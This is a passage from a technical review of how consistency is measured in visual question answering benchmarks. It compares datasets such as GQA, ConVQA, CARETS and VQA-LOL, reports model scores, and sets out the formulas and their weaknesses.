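| Most common answer for a broad group of questions, such as colours | 28.93 | 51.78 |
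| Most common answer for a narrow group, such as apple colours | 31.31 | 54.34 |
| CNN, sees only the image | 17.82 | 62.40 |
| LSTM, sees only the question | 41.07 | 68.68 |
| CNN and LSTM combined | 46.55 | 74.57 |
| BottomUp | 49.74 | 78.71 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 81.59 |
| People | 89.3 | 98.4 |

Consistency rises with accuracy, except in the image-only model. The best model wrongly answered 18% of the questions implied by its own correct answers, while people wrongly answered under 2%.

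The human figures come from 4,000 random questions. Five crowd workers answered each one, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. A majority vote removes individual slips, so one person answering alone would probably score lower. Hudson and Manning don't explain how they scored human consistency from this sample, and questions drawn at random from millions would seldom include both a question and the ones it implies.

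In their discussion of the results, Hudson and Manning write that models such as the LSTM contradict themselves "almost half the time", but their table gives the LSTM a failure rate of 31%. A caption in the appendix agrees with the table, giving 69% to 82% consistency for the deep learning models. The phrase fits the two baselines that return the most common answer, which have failure rates of 48% and 46%. It may be left over from an earlier version of the results, as may the abstract's figure of 42.1% for the accuracy of a "blind" LSTM, which is 41.07% in the table. The table's figures are the ones to use, and later papers repeat them.

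The image-only model is a bigger problem for the metric. It doesn't receive the question, so it gives the same answer to every question about a photograph. Its accuracy is 1.74% on open questions and 36.05% on the rest, so nearly all of its correct answers must be "yes" or "no". Yet its consistency is 62.40%, only six points below the LSTM's and higher than that of both baselines that use the question.

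When a model that always gives the same answer gets the original question right, it gets an implied question right exactly when both have the same official answer. Its score of 62.40% is therefore the average share of implied questions that have the same answer as their source, among the source questions it got right. The score depends on the dataset's answers, not on any understanding of the questions. Always answering "yes" helped in the VQA test for the same reason.

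Hudson and Manning argue that consistency is more robust than accuracy against educated guesses because it depends on the connections between related questions. Their own results are evidence against this, since the image-only model has the lowest accuracy of the seven systems but is more consistent than two of them. A consistency score of 80% is also less impressive when a model that ignores the question can reach 62%.

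### Does the wording cause the contradictions?

MAC has to interpret the English question before it can reason about the image. To measure how much this step lowers its scores, Hudson and Manning trained it on the functional programs instead of the text. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7% and consistency from 81.59% to 85.85%. The programs use a small, fixed vocabulary, while the questions have synonyms and hundreds of possible structures.

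Removing the English therefore eliminated about a quarter of the failures on implied questions. The rest must have some other cause, such as misidentifying an object or losing track of a relation. Hudson and Manning also gave the model the scene graph directly, so that it no longer had to recognise anything, and accuracy rose again. They report no consistency scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the contradictions persisted.

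### Later models

GQA became an annual challenge, and the scores rose quickly. *Learning by Abstraction* (2019) introduces the Neural State Machine, a model that predicts a scene graph for the image and moves its attention from object to object along the relations between them. The paper compares it with the best single models from the 2019 challenge, listed in the first rows below. The last four rows come from HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Gqa Test2019*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard. Its accuracy figures for the Neural State Machine and for the team from Kakao Brain match those in *Learning by Abstraction*, but it is still a weaker source than the paper.

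| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 54.06 | 81.59 |
| SK T-Brain | 59.19 | 90.78 |
| GRN | 59.37 | 88.63 |
| Dream | 59.72 | 91.71 |
| LXMERT | 60.34 | 92.84 |
| Neural State Machine | 63.17 | 93.25 |
| MDETR | 62.45 | 93.95 |
| VinVL | 64.65 | 94.35 |
| Kakao Brain | 73.33 | 77.02 |
| DREAM+Unicoder-VL | 76.04 | 91.47 |

Consistency improved far more than accuracy between MAC and LXMERT. MAC gave wrong answers to 46% of the balanced questions and failed on 18% of the implied questions, while LXMERT's rates were 40% and 7%. Better use of the programs can't be the main reason, because LXMERT used only the questions and answers and was still more consistent than SK T-Brain, which trained on the programs as an extra signal.

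The scores for LXMERT come from *Learning by Abstraction*. The model's own paper, *LXMERT* (2019), reports only accuracy on GQA. The "Cons" column in its results covers a different dataset, NLVR2, and gives the share of sentences for which the model judged every related pair of images correctly. LXMERT's 42.1% on that measure is not comparable to the 92.84% for GQA.

Kakao Brain is the exception to the general rise. It won the 2019 GQA challenge, according to the programme of the VQA (2019) workshop, and its accuracy was 19 points above MAC's, but its consistency was lower than MAC's. The accuracy ranking would not have revealed this weakness. The leaderboard includes no explanation. The system may have done well on the balanced questions, which determine accuracy, and much worse on the others, which supply many of the implied questions.

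Scores also vary between splits of the data. *Logically Consistent Loss for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that a copy of MAC had 55.80% accuracy and 74.54% consistency on GQA's test-dev split. A change to its training raised consistency to 79.21%. The original 74.54% is seven points below MAC's consistency on the test set, though the copy's accuracy was slightly higher. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two copies of MAC, but scores from different splits still aren't directly comparable.

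### Why recent models report accuracy alone

Developers of vision-language models still use GQA, but they appear to report only accuracy on it. *CHIRP* (2025), which compares such models by the size of their components, is one example. Codesota's *GQA* page, which collects published results, lists four entries and a single metric, with AIMv2 highest at 73.30%. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Wireless Visual Question Answering* (2024) does report GQA consistency, but for a system that sends descriptions of images over a noisy radio channel. Its result reflects what information survives transmission, so it is weak evidence of how consistent a general vision-language model is.

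Measuring consistency takes much more computation than measuring accuracy, which probably discourages researchers from reporting it. The official script computes consistency only on request, and it then requires an answer to every question in the full set. In the test-dev split, which Stanford recommends on its GQA page for measuring progress during development, that means 172,174 answers instead of the 12,578 needed for accuracy, or nearly 14 times as many. The extra work was manageable for the small networks of 2019, but it takes far more computation with a large model. The usual GQA run for LLaVA-1.5, a well-known vision-language model, covers only the balanced questions, so it can't produce a consistency score.

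Exact matching is also a problem for models that tend to answer in sentences. Liu (2024) therefore ends each GQA question with an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, as described in the supplement to the LLaVA-1.5 paper.

The numbers above are therefore for systems from the first few years of the benchmark. Vision-language models with around 73% accuracy may be more consistent than LXMERT or less so. Kakao Brain's result is a reason not to infer consistency from accuracy.

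### Errors in the scene graphs

Errors in the graphs can make the answer key wrong. *CHIRP* reports a manual check of 100 random GQA questions, nine of which had a wrong official answer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 3.4% to 14.6%. Other questions were ambiguous and had more than one valid answer. The crowd workers' majority answer also differed from the key on 10.7% of questions, in some cases probably because the key was wrong.

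Some of these errors affect consistency less than accuracy. Suppose the graph lists a green apple as red. The official answers to "What color is the apple?", "Is the apple red?" and "Is the apple green?" are then all wrong, but they agree with each other. A model that correctly answers "green" loses a point of accuracy, but its consistency is unaffected because the score considers only questions where the model's answer matches the official one. For the same reason, a model that answers all three questions as if the apple were red gets full marks for consistency.

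Missing objects are a bigger problem. If a photograph has an apple on each side of the plate and the graph lists only the left one, a model can correctly say that there is an apple to the left of the plate. Asked whether the plate is to the right of the apple, it may answer "no" based on the other apple. This is scored as a contradiction, though the two answers are compatible. The object detectors should catch some of these cases, and the human consistency of 98.4% suggests that few remain, but that figure comes from the unexplained sample.

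### How natural are the questions?

Hudson and Manning concede that GQA's questions are less natural than those in other datasets. For one photograph, a VQA worker asked "Why is the person using an umbrella?", while GQA has "Are there men to the left of the person that is holding the umbrella?". GQA's questions are longer than VQA 2.0's, averaging 7.9 words against 6.2, and more of them combine several steps (52% against 3%). The generator also makes grammatical mistakes, as in "Is the giraffe is behind the man?". GQA leaves out questions that ask about intentions, need outside knowledge or require reading text in the image.

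As evidence that the questions are nonetheless realistic, Hudson and Manning trained MAC on GQA and tested it on VQA. It scored 52.1%, and 60.5% after some further training on VQA. They call these results "quite good", but training on GQA transfers only partly to human questions, since the same model scores 68.3% when trained on VQA from the start, and a simple CNN and LSTM trained on VQA reaches 51.6%.

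Stiff wording matters less in a test of consistency than in a test of conversation, because the implied answer follows from the program even if the English is awkward. But a model can still fail an implied question because it misinterpreted the phrasing. MAC improved when it was given programs instead of English, which shows that this happens.

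## Do models stay consistent when the link needs common sense or several steps?

GQA's rules mostly link facts already in a scene graph, and its generator leaves out questions that need outside knowledge. People often make looser or longer links. Someone who sees yellow bananas will say they are ripe. Someone who sees beer in a fridge and a man without shoes can answer any question that joins those two facts with "and" or "or". Between 2019 and 2022, several groups built datasets to test such links. They tested models such as BUTD, Pythia and LXMERT, which are older than today's vision-language models.

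### ConVQA: several questions about one fact

Ray and colleagues' dataset, ConVQA (short for "consistent VQA"), groups questions into sets, and each set is about one fact in one image. Software generated one part of the dataset, and crowd workers wrote the other.

For the software's part, which tests logic, Ray and colleagues used the scene graphs of Visual Genome, the source of most of GQA's graphs. They treated each triplet in a graph, such as "man, standing near, tree", as one fact and inserted its words into fixed patterns. The paper's appendix, *Supplementary*, lists the patterns. The triplet about the man gives these questions:

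- "Is man standing near tree?", with the answer "yes"
- "Is there man?", with the answer "yes"
- "Is there tree?", with the answer "yes"
- "Who is standing near tree?", with the answer "man"
- the opening question again with a different object in place of the man or the tree, with the answer "no"

Attributes work similarly. A white cup gives "What color is cup? white", "Is the cup white? yes" and "Is the cup black? no". The category "color" and the opposite "black" come from WordNet, and Ray and colleagues wrote their own list of opposites for words that WordNet handled badly.

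Questions with the answer "no" are the least reliable, as in GQA. The software checks that the graph shows no such object near the tree, but the graphs are incomplete, so some of these answers are wrong. Counting questions had the same problem, and the dataset leaves them out.

The result was 880,141 question-answer pairs on 70,292 images, grouped into 255,910 sets that average 3.4 questions each. Crowd workers then removed wrong or unnatural questions from a smaller test set, leaving 12,325 pairs on 725 images.

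For the common-sense part, Ray and colleagues showed workers question-answer pairs from VQA 2.0 and asked them to write new questions about the same fact. They told the workers to avoid simple rewording and to write questions that take common sense to answer consistently. For example, if a balloon is red, the answer to "Is the balloon the same color as tomato sauce?" should be "yes". The workers wrote about 3.5 pairs for each of 6,439 images.

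Ray and colleagues then tested BUTD, which they had trained only on VQA 2.0. All figures are percentages.

| | Logic part | Common-sense part |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single questions | 70.34 | 60.03 |
| Average accuracy within a set | 71.36 | 59.61 |
| Sets with every question right (perfect consistency) | 36.25 | 26.13 |

BUTD answered most single questions correctly, but it answered every question in a set correctly only about a third of the time on the logic part and a quarter of the time on the common-sense part. The workers' questions were not unusually hard individually, since BUTD's accuracy on VQA 2.0 itself was 63.58%. Perfect consistency is a demanding measure, however, because a set can fail when the model overlooks an object such as a tree, even if no two answers contradict each other.

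XAITK's web page *The Consistent Visual Question Answering (ConVQA) Dataset* reports a higher figure of 55% perfect consistency for existing models on sets of five logic questions. This matches the 54.68% that BUTD reached after further training on ConVQA's own questions, while a model without that training reached 36.25%.

Common-sense links are also less certain than logical ones. In one published example, BUTD answered that two people were skiing and that two people were snowboarding in the same photograph. The second answer was wrong, but the answers are compatible because a photograph could show both. In another example, BUTD called a hot dog bun both processed and healthy, which is a contradiction only if processed bread is always unhealthy. Ribeiro and colleagues had people answer the implied questions without seeing the image. Ray and colleagues did not report a test like this, so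 it is unclear how many of the workers' links hold for every image.

Goel and colleagues criticised ConVQA for pairs with no real connection, such as "Has he worn sneaker? yes" and "Where is this photo? street". Their example is fair, but it comes from a question generator that Ray and colleagues used for training, so it is weak evidence about the questions in the test sets.

### Reasoning questions and what lies behind them

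Some questions depend on the answers to simpler ones. In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) divided VQA's questions into two types. Perception questions ask only about what is visible, such as "Is the ball shiny?" or "What is next to the table?". Reasoning questions also need logic or knowledge of the world, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?". In their opening example, a model answered "yes" to the ripeness question, but when asked whether the bananas, which were yellow, were mostly green or yellow, it answered "green".

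To find out how often this happens, they built a dataset called VQA-Introspect in three steps:

1. They wrote text rules to filter out perception questions, such as those that begin with "How many" or contain the word "color". About 18% of VQA's questions remained.
2. Crowd workers checked that the remaining questions needed reasoning, and Selvaraju and colleagues dropped any whose answer was in dispute. This left about 13% of VQA.
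3. For each question, three workers wrote the perception questions that a person would need to answer first, along with their answers.

The dataset has about 238,000 of these sub-questions, an average of 3.1 per reasoning question. Many are about things the reasoning question doesn't mention. For example, one sub-question for "Is the airplane taking off or landing?" is "Are the wheels out?". Selvaraju and colleagues found that the noun phrases in the two kinds of question overlapped in only 24% of cases.

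To test whether the sub-questions contain enough information, workers also answered the reasoning questions using the sub-questions and their answers, without seeing the image. The majority answer was right for 89.3% of the questions, compared with 52% when workers had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

Pythia, the model tested, was trained on VQA 2.0. The table shows how often it got a reasoning question and one of its sub-questions right, as percentages of all such pairs.

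| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning question right | 50.05 | 19.73 |
| Reasoning question wrong | 17.40 | 12.83 |

When Pythia answered the reasoning question correctly, it got the sub-question wrong 28.27% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 28.14%. The conference version also has different numbers because it used an earlier form of the dataset and a different model.) In 9.02% of cases, Pythia answered the reasoning question correctly but got all of that question's sub-questions wrong.

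The table also shows that the two answers are only weakly connected. Pythia answered 67% of all sub-questions correctly. If its answers to the two kinds of question were unrelated, its consistency would also be about 67%. It is actually 72%, so knowing that Pythia judged the ripeness correctly tells us little about whether it will get the colour right.

But a wrong answer to a sub-question does not always contradict a correct answer to the reasoning question. The workers' test showed that the sub-questions usually settle the reasoning question, whereas the consistency score assumes the reverse, that a model with the right answer to the reasoning question must also get the sub-question right. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A model might, for instance, judge that bananas are ripe from their black spots without working out whether they are mostly green or yellow. They consider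 a shortcut or a lucky guess more likely, and the weak connection between Pythia's answers supports this view.

They regard the 17.40% of pairs with a correct sub-question answer and a wrong reasoning answer as clear failures of reasoning. This is too strong for single pairs, because the workers saw all the sub-questions together, and one sub-question alone may not settle the reasoning question. For example, knowing that a plane's wheels are out isn't enough to tell whether it is taking off or landing.

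Newer models can write out the intermediate steps of their reasoning. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split this reasoning into perception steps and reasoning steps, and used other vision-language models to judge whether each perception step matched the image. They found that models can reach a correct answer through a false description of the image.

### GQA-Sub: taking a long question apart

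Selvaraju and colleagues relied on people to decide what a question depends on. For questions that need several steps, GQA's functional programs already contain this information, and Jing and colleagues used the programs to write sub-questions automatically. Their example asks which animal is watching "the black television above the DVD player", and the answer is "cat". A reader can learn from the question alone that there is a DVD player and that a black television is above it.

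The software finds the known parts in the program, confirms that they appear in the scene graph, and starts from the part that the others depend on, here the DVD player. It then produces sub-questions such as:

- "Is there a DVD player?", with the answer "yes"
- "Is the black television above or under the DVD player?", with the answer "above"
- "What color is the television above the DVD player?", with the answer "black"

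Some sub-questions include a wrong detail so that the answer is "no". For a question about food on a metal counter, one sub-question asks whether there is a wooden counter. Jing and colleagues also balanced the answers to make guessing harder. GQA-Sub has 351,272 sub-questions for GQA's training questions and 45,043 for its validation questions, the two sets with public scene graphs.

The reasoning consistency score, RC(k), is the share of correctly answered long questions with at least k sub-questions for which the model also answered every sub-question correctly. Jing and colleagues tested MAC, two newer models (LCGN and MMN), and a model that sees only the question. All figures are percentages.

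| Model | Accuracy, long questions | Accuracy, sub-questions | RC(1) | RC(2) | RC(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.86 | 41.16 | 31.60 | 18.81 | 7.31 |
| MAC | 62.08 | 62.63 | 56.10 | 41.67 | 33.96 |
| LCGN | 64.16 | 63.74 | 57.37 | 44.32 | 35.09 |
| MMN | 65.05 | 64.46 | 58.79 | 43.98 | 33.96 |

Even when MAC, LCGN and MMN answered a long question correctly, they got at least one of its sub-questions wrong more than 40% of the time. With three or more sub-questions, this rose to about 65%. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because more sub-questions mean more chances for a mistake.

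The accuracy columns are more surprising because the models did no better on the sub-questions than on the long questions, even though a sub-question covers only part of the long question and should be easier. Pythia showed a similar pattern, with 67% accuracy on sub-questions and 70% on reasoning questions. A likely explanation is that models often answer the long question without working through the steps, for example by guessing a typical answer from its wording. The question-only model, which can only guess from the wording, got 44% of the long questions right.

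MAC scored 56.10% here, far below its 81.59% on GQA's own consistency measure, although the images and questions come from the same source. Jing and colleagues point out that many of GQA's implied questions are rewordings or near-copies of each other. In their example, one question has 27 implied questions, most similar or identical, while another has only one. RC(k) also gives no partial credit, unlike GQA's score.

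### Joining questions with "and", "or" and "not"

Logical words offer another way to build a longer question from short ones. In *VQA-LOL*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) combined yes/no questions from VQA 2.0. They used only questions on which all the annotators had agreed, about a fifth of the dataset, so that they could treat each one as simply true or false. The answer to a combined question then follows from the answers to its parts. One of their images shows a man without shoes in front of an open fridge that contains beer:

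| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there beer? | yes |
| Is the man wearing shoes? | no |
| Is the man not wearing shoes? | yes |
| Is there beer and is the man wearing shoes? | no |
| Is there beer or is the man wearing shoes? | yes |
| Is there no beer or is the man wearing shoes? | no |

LXMERT answered the questions about beer and shoes correctly but got the one with "not" wrong.

Each pair of original questions gives ten new ones, eight of which contain a negation. The resulting dataset, VQA-Compose, has 1.25 million questions. A companion dataset, VQA-Supplement, has 2.55 million questions that combine VQA questions with new ones about objects and captions. It includes questions about plausible but absent objects, such as a wine glass in a picture that contains a bottle.

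LXMERT, trained on VQA 2.0 alone, answered 86.65% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly. On the combined questions, its accuracy fell to about chance, with 50.79% on VQA-Compose and 50.51% on VQA-Supplement. Another model, MCAN, scored 52.42% on VQA-Compose.

When Gokhale and colleagues gave LXMERT the parts of each VQA-Compose question separately and combined its answers with the correct logical formula, accuracy rose from 50.79% to 86.38%. LXMERT therefore had most of the information it needed. For at least 35% of the questions, the combined answer was right and the direct answer was wrong, so LXMERT's answer to the whole question contradicted its own answers to the parts.

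The combined questions are odd English, though. They average 12 words, twice the length of VQA's, and people don't always answer them logically. Gokhale and colleagues give the example of "Did you eat the pizza and did you like it?" A person might reply "Yes, but I did not like it", but the logical answer is "no". Negative questions are worse. If a man is wearing a hat, the dataset's correct answer to "Is he not wearing a hat?" is "no", but many English speakers would say "Yes, he is". Gokhale and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on these questions.

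### Negation in CARETS

Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, tested negation separately from "and" and "or", and also measured human performance. They generated over 190,000 pairs of short questions from GQA's scene graphs, using nearly 200 patterns. Three of their six tests use questions that differ in meaning. The other three change the wording, the word order or irrelevant parts of the image.

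Jimenez and colleagues scored each pair in three ways. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Comprehensive accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers both questions correctly. Self-consistency is the share of pairs in which the model's two answers match or differ as the test requires, whether or not they are correct. The team trained six models on GQA and compared them with the majority answer of five crowd workers. The table shows self-consistency in per cent.

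| Test | Example | Lowest and highest model | LXMERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader and narrower terms, same answer | Do you see a jogging woman? / a jogging person? | 70.5–83.5 | 83.5 | 94.0 |
| Opposites, different answer | Is the wood table short? / long? | 10.5–71.1 | 71.1 | 89.0 |
| Negation, different answer | Are there any apples? / Are there no apples? | 17.8–28.1 | 28.1 | 88.5 |

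For negation, even LXMERT gave different answers to the two questions in only 28% of pairs. Random guessing would do so half of the time, so something pushed the models towards the same answer. A model that ignored the word "no" would get exactly one question in each pair right, so its accuracy would be 50% and its self-consistency and comprehensive accuracy would both be zero. LXMERT came fairly close to this, with 52% accuracy, 28% self-consistency and 17% comprehensive accuracy.

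Someone who looks at a picture without apples might answer "no" to both "Are there any apples?" and "Are there no apples?", using the second "no" to mean "no, there aren't any". That person would be consistent but score zero. This is unlikely to explain most of the models' failures, because people gave different answers to the two questions in 88.5% of pairs. The ambiguity may still have lowered human accuracy on this test, which was 78%.

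Ambiguity also affects the other two tests. A table of medium length is neither short nor long, so answering "no" to both questions can be correct. Jimenez and colleagues removed unintuitive opposites by hand to limit this. In the test of broader and narrower terms, a model can consistently answer "yes" when asked if a person is jogging and "no" when asked if a woman is jogging, but the score counts this as a failure because the answers differ. The answers contradict each other only if the model says "yes" for the woman and "no" for the person.

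Several models were less self-consistent when the second question used a broader term, as in going from "steak" to "meat", than when it used a narrower one. A model called MMBT scored 61% with broader terms and 80% with narrower ones. But the correct answer was "yes" for the broader terms and "no" for the narrower ones, so a tendency to answer "no" could produce the same gap.

On CARETS, LXMERT correctly answered 81% of the questions with "and" and 62% of those with "or". It sometimes answered "or" questions by choosing one of the options, and 9% of its answers to them were neither "yes" nor "no". Many people would also answer "Is there a cat or a dog?" with "a dog".

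### Simple links in human wording

Goel and colleagues collected VQA-Implications, a dataset that serves as a comparison because its links need neither several steps nor much common sense. They picked 10,500 questions at random from VQA 2.0 and had annotators write a logical equivalence, a necessary condition and a mutual exclusion for each. The dataset has 30,963 questions. Because people wrote the implications, it can include implications of yes/no questions, which the rules of Ribeiro and colleagues mostly failed to convert.

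| Model | Consistency, rule-based questions | Consistency, VQA-Implications |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 65.3 | 67.14 |
| BAN | 69.0 | 66.57 |
| Pythia | 70.0 | 70.89 |

As before, the score counts an implied question only if the model answered the original question correctly. No model's score changed by more than 2.5 points between the two sets, which agrees with the 2019 finding that awkward phrasing does not explain the failures.

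As in the 2019 test, a program that always answers "yes" is harder to beat than random guessing. If the correct answer is "no" only for mutual exclusions, that program would score about 67%. BUTD and BAN did no better than this, and Pythia did only four points better. Goel and colleagues don't break down the results on human-written questions by type, so it's unclear how much the models relied on "yes".

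### Which links were hardest?

The table shows results for models that had not yet trained on the new questions. Most of the figures measure different things, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Dataset | What links the questions | Model | What the score measures | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVQA, logic | One fact from a scene graph | BUTD | Sets with every answer right | 36.25 |
| ConVQA, common sense | One fact plus everyday knowledge | BUTD | Sets with every answer right | 26.13 |
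| VQA-Introspect | Perception behind reasoning | Pythia | Sub-questions right, if the main answer is right | 71.73 |
| GQA-Sub | Parts of a long question | MMN | All sub-questions right, if the main answer is right | 58.79 |
| VQA-Compose | "And", "or" and "not" | LXMERT | Combined questions right | 50.79 |
| CARETS, negation | "Not" or "no" | LXMERT | Pairs with different answers | 28.1 |
| VQA-Implications | Simple implication | Pythia | Implied questions right, if the original answer is right | 70.89 |

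Negation seems to be the hardest link. CARETS gave six models three tests with the same scoring rule, and all six were far less self-consistent on negation than on broader and narrower terms. Five also did much worse on negation than on opposites. The exception, the simplest network, scored 10.5% on opposites and 17.8% on negation. LXMERT's drop to 50.79% on VQA-Compose also suggests that negation is hard, since most of the questions contain one. But Gokhale and colleagues report accuracy for each logical formula only after retraining, so the drop may be partly due to "and" and "or".

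The effect of common sense is harder to isolate. BUTD's perfect consistency was 10 points lower on ConVQA's common-sense part than on its logic part, which suggests that common-sense links are harder, but the two parts also differ in who wrote the questions, and the common-sense part includes counting questions, on which BUTD's accuracy was 31.39%. BUTD's accuracy on single questions was also 10 points lower on the common-sense part, so it may have failed more sets there because the individual questions were harder.

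Pythia's scores are some evidence that needing common sense does not have a large effect on consistency. Pythia scored 71.73% on VQA-Introspect, where the links often rely on everyday knowledge, and 70.89% on VQA-Implications, where the links are simple. Both scores start from correct answers to VQA 2.0 questions. However, a score of 71% is less impressive on VQA-Implications, because all its questions are yes/no, while VQA-Introspect also has open questions, which are harder to guess.

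Several other comparisons fail for more basic reasons. GQA-Sub and VQA-Introspect both use sub-questions, but GQA-Sub's RC(k) score requires every sub-question to be answered correctly, while VQA-Introspect's score counts each one separately. LXMERT was tested on both VQA-LOL and CARETS, but it was trained on VQA 2.0 for VQA-LOL and on GQA for CARETS. Only Jimenez and colleagues measured how consistently people answer, so for the other datasets it is unclear how much of the models' inconsistency comes from ambiguous questions or loose links between questions.

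A cleaner comparison would keep the logical link the same and vary only the kind of reasoning. ConVBench, the benchmark in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, does this by pairing each image with two logically equivalent questions across six categories, including common-sense reasoning, complex counting and spatial reasoning.

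## What does a consistency score show, and what does it miss?

Most published consistency scores use one of four types of formula, and the same answers can score 0% with one type and 100% with another.

### Four families of formula

Ribeiro and colleagues and Hudson and Manning measure accuracy on implied questions, given a correct original answer. Suppose a test lists $N$ implications. For implication $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model accepts the sufficient pair and 0 if it rejects it, and define $n_i$ in the same way for the necessary pair. Both pairs carry correct answers, so accepting a pair means answering its question correctly. With all implications pooled, the score is

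$$\text{implied accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i s_i n_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Ray and colleagues score sets of questions about one fact and don't distinguish between an original question and the ones it implies. If there are $K$ sets, and the model answers $c_j$ of the $m_j$ questions in set $j$ correctly, then

$$\text{perfect consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[c_j = m_j] \qquad \text{average consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{c_j}{m_j}$$

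where $\mathbb{1}[c_j = m_j]$ is 1 if every answer in the set is correct and 0 otherwise.

Tascon-Morales and colleagues count violations and divide by all the implications in the test, including those whose sufficient pair the model rejects:

$$\text{implications respected} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i (1 - n_i)}{N}$$

The fourth family comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which covers natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The paper gives rules that link a model's decisions about different sentences. For example, if a model decides that "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is travelling to Berlin", and that "John is travelling to Berlin" contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", it must also decide that the first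 sentence contradicts the last.

For each group of linked examples $x$ in a dataset $D$, let $V(x)$ be 1 if the model breaks at least one rule, and let $H(x)$ be 1 if the "if" part of at least one rule holds. The global violation rate $\rho$ and the conditional violation rate $\tau$ are

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_x V(x)}{|D|} \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_x V(x)}{\sum_x H(x)}$$

The two rates can differ greatly. Li and colleagues tested the language model BERT on 100,000 sentence pairs in both orders, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. In one run, BERT labeled 26,803 of the pairs a contradiction in at least one order, and it gave 16,091 of these a different label in the other order. That makes the global rate 16.1% and the conditional rate 60.0%. BERT broke the rule in the Berlin example on 1.8% of all sentence triples, but on 49.6% of the triples to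 which the rule applied.

A model can lower its global rate by rarely making the decisions that trigger a rule. After further training with penalties for breaking the rules, BERT's global rate on the same test fell to 1.3%, but its conditional rate fell only to 24.4%. It now called just 5,327 pairs a contradiction in either order. A model that labels everything "neutral" never triggers a rule, so its global rate is zero and its conditional rate is undefined.

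The conditional rate also works for other kinds of questions. *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022) adapts it to questions about the parts of everyday objects and reports violation rates of 19% to 43% for two language models.

### Three models and one red rose

Suppose a photograph shows one red rose, and three models answer four questions about it.

| Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
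|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the rose? | red | red | white | white |
| Is it red? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Is there a rose? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it white? | no | yes | yes | no |

Model A's answers describe the rose as both red and white. Model B's answers are wrong about the colour, but they coherently describe a white rose. Model C's answers describe the rose first as white, then as red and not white.

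Suppose the colour question is the original and the test lists three implications. Each goes from "What colour is the rose? red" to the correct answer to one of the other questions. The scores are as follows.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy | 2/3 | left out | left out |
| Perfect consistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average consistency | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Implications respected | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
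| Implications respected, reverse implication added | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Breaks at least one rule | yes | no | no |
| Breaks at least one rule, reverse implication added | yes | no | yes |

Implied accuracy leaves out C because its answer to the original question is wrong. The share of implications respected includes C but gives it a perfect score, because the rule applies only to models that call the rose red, and C calls it white. C also answers yes to "Is it red?", but this contradiction counts only if the test includes the reverse implication, from "Is it red? yes" to "What colour is the rose? red".

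Perfect and average consistency have a different weakness. B's coherence doesn't raise its score on either measure, and its average consistency is far below that of the two models that contradict themselves.

A test's list of implications therefore matters as much as its formula. Ribeiro and colleagues' generator only derives new questions from a dataset's questions, so it would miss C. GQA starts from every balanced question that a model answers correctly, so it would catch C if "Is it red?" were one of those questions and GQA's rules led from it back to the question about colour.

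### Why a less accurate model can look more consistent

Implied accuracy and the share of implications respected count the same failures but divide them by different totals. The two scores are related by

$$1 - \text{implications respected} = (\text{share of sufficient pairs accepted}) \times (1 - \text{implied accuracy})$$

Suppose two models both fail 30% of the implied questions that follow their correct answers, but one accepts 90% of the sufficient pairs and the other accepts 50%. The first satisfies 73% of all implications and the second 85%, so the less accurate model looks more consistent. A model that got every sufficient pair wrong would score 100%.

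The same relation gives a rough conversion between published scores. SAAA, one of the 2019 VQA models, had an accuracy of 61.5% and an implied accuracy of 72.7%. If it was equally accurate on the questions that had implications, it respected about 83% of the implications. A reader who compared 72.7% for SAAA with 83% for another model could mistake the difference in formulas for progress.

The denominator may also explain a discrepancy in the paper by Tascon-Morales and colleagues. They report that LXMERT respected 76.24% of implications on VQA-Introspect, but they also count 5,771 inconsistencies and 44,111 consistent samples, which would make the score 88%. The second figure may be higher because its total includes pairs of questions that have no logical relation and so can't be inconsistent.

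Their score also depends on a language model, because VQA-Introspect doesn't record which questions imply which. Tascon-Morales and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs of yes/no questions by hand, trained BERT on them, and used it to predict the relations for the rest. BERT's accuracy was 78.67%, and its errors included pairs with negations. Some of LXMERT's apparent contradictions may therefore come from implications that BERT predicted wrongly.

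In the hand labels, 60% of the pairs had an implication in one direction only, 11% in the opposite direction only, and 17% in both directions, while 12% were unrelated. If the reasoning question comes first in each pair, as it seems to, a correct answer to it implies the answer to the sub-question in only 28% of pairs. The score that Selvaraju and colleagues used on this dataset depends on that implication holding for every pair.

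### Scoring well by always saying yes

Model A answered "yes" to every yes/no question. Always answering "yes" would score about 76% on the VQA implications, because about that share of the answers are "yes".

One remedy is to give equal weight to equivalence, where the answer is "yes", and mutual exclusion, where it is "no". A model that always says "yes" then scores 50%, as does one that always says "no" or flips a coin. SAAA scores 59.5%, BAN 61.8% and Count 62.0%, only about 10 to 12 points better than a model that ignores the question. BAN, which had the lowest original average, moves up to second.

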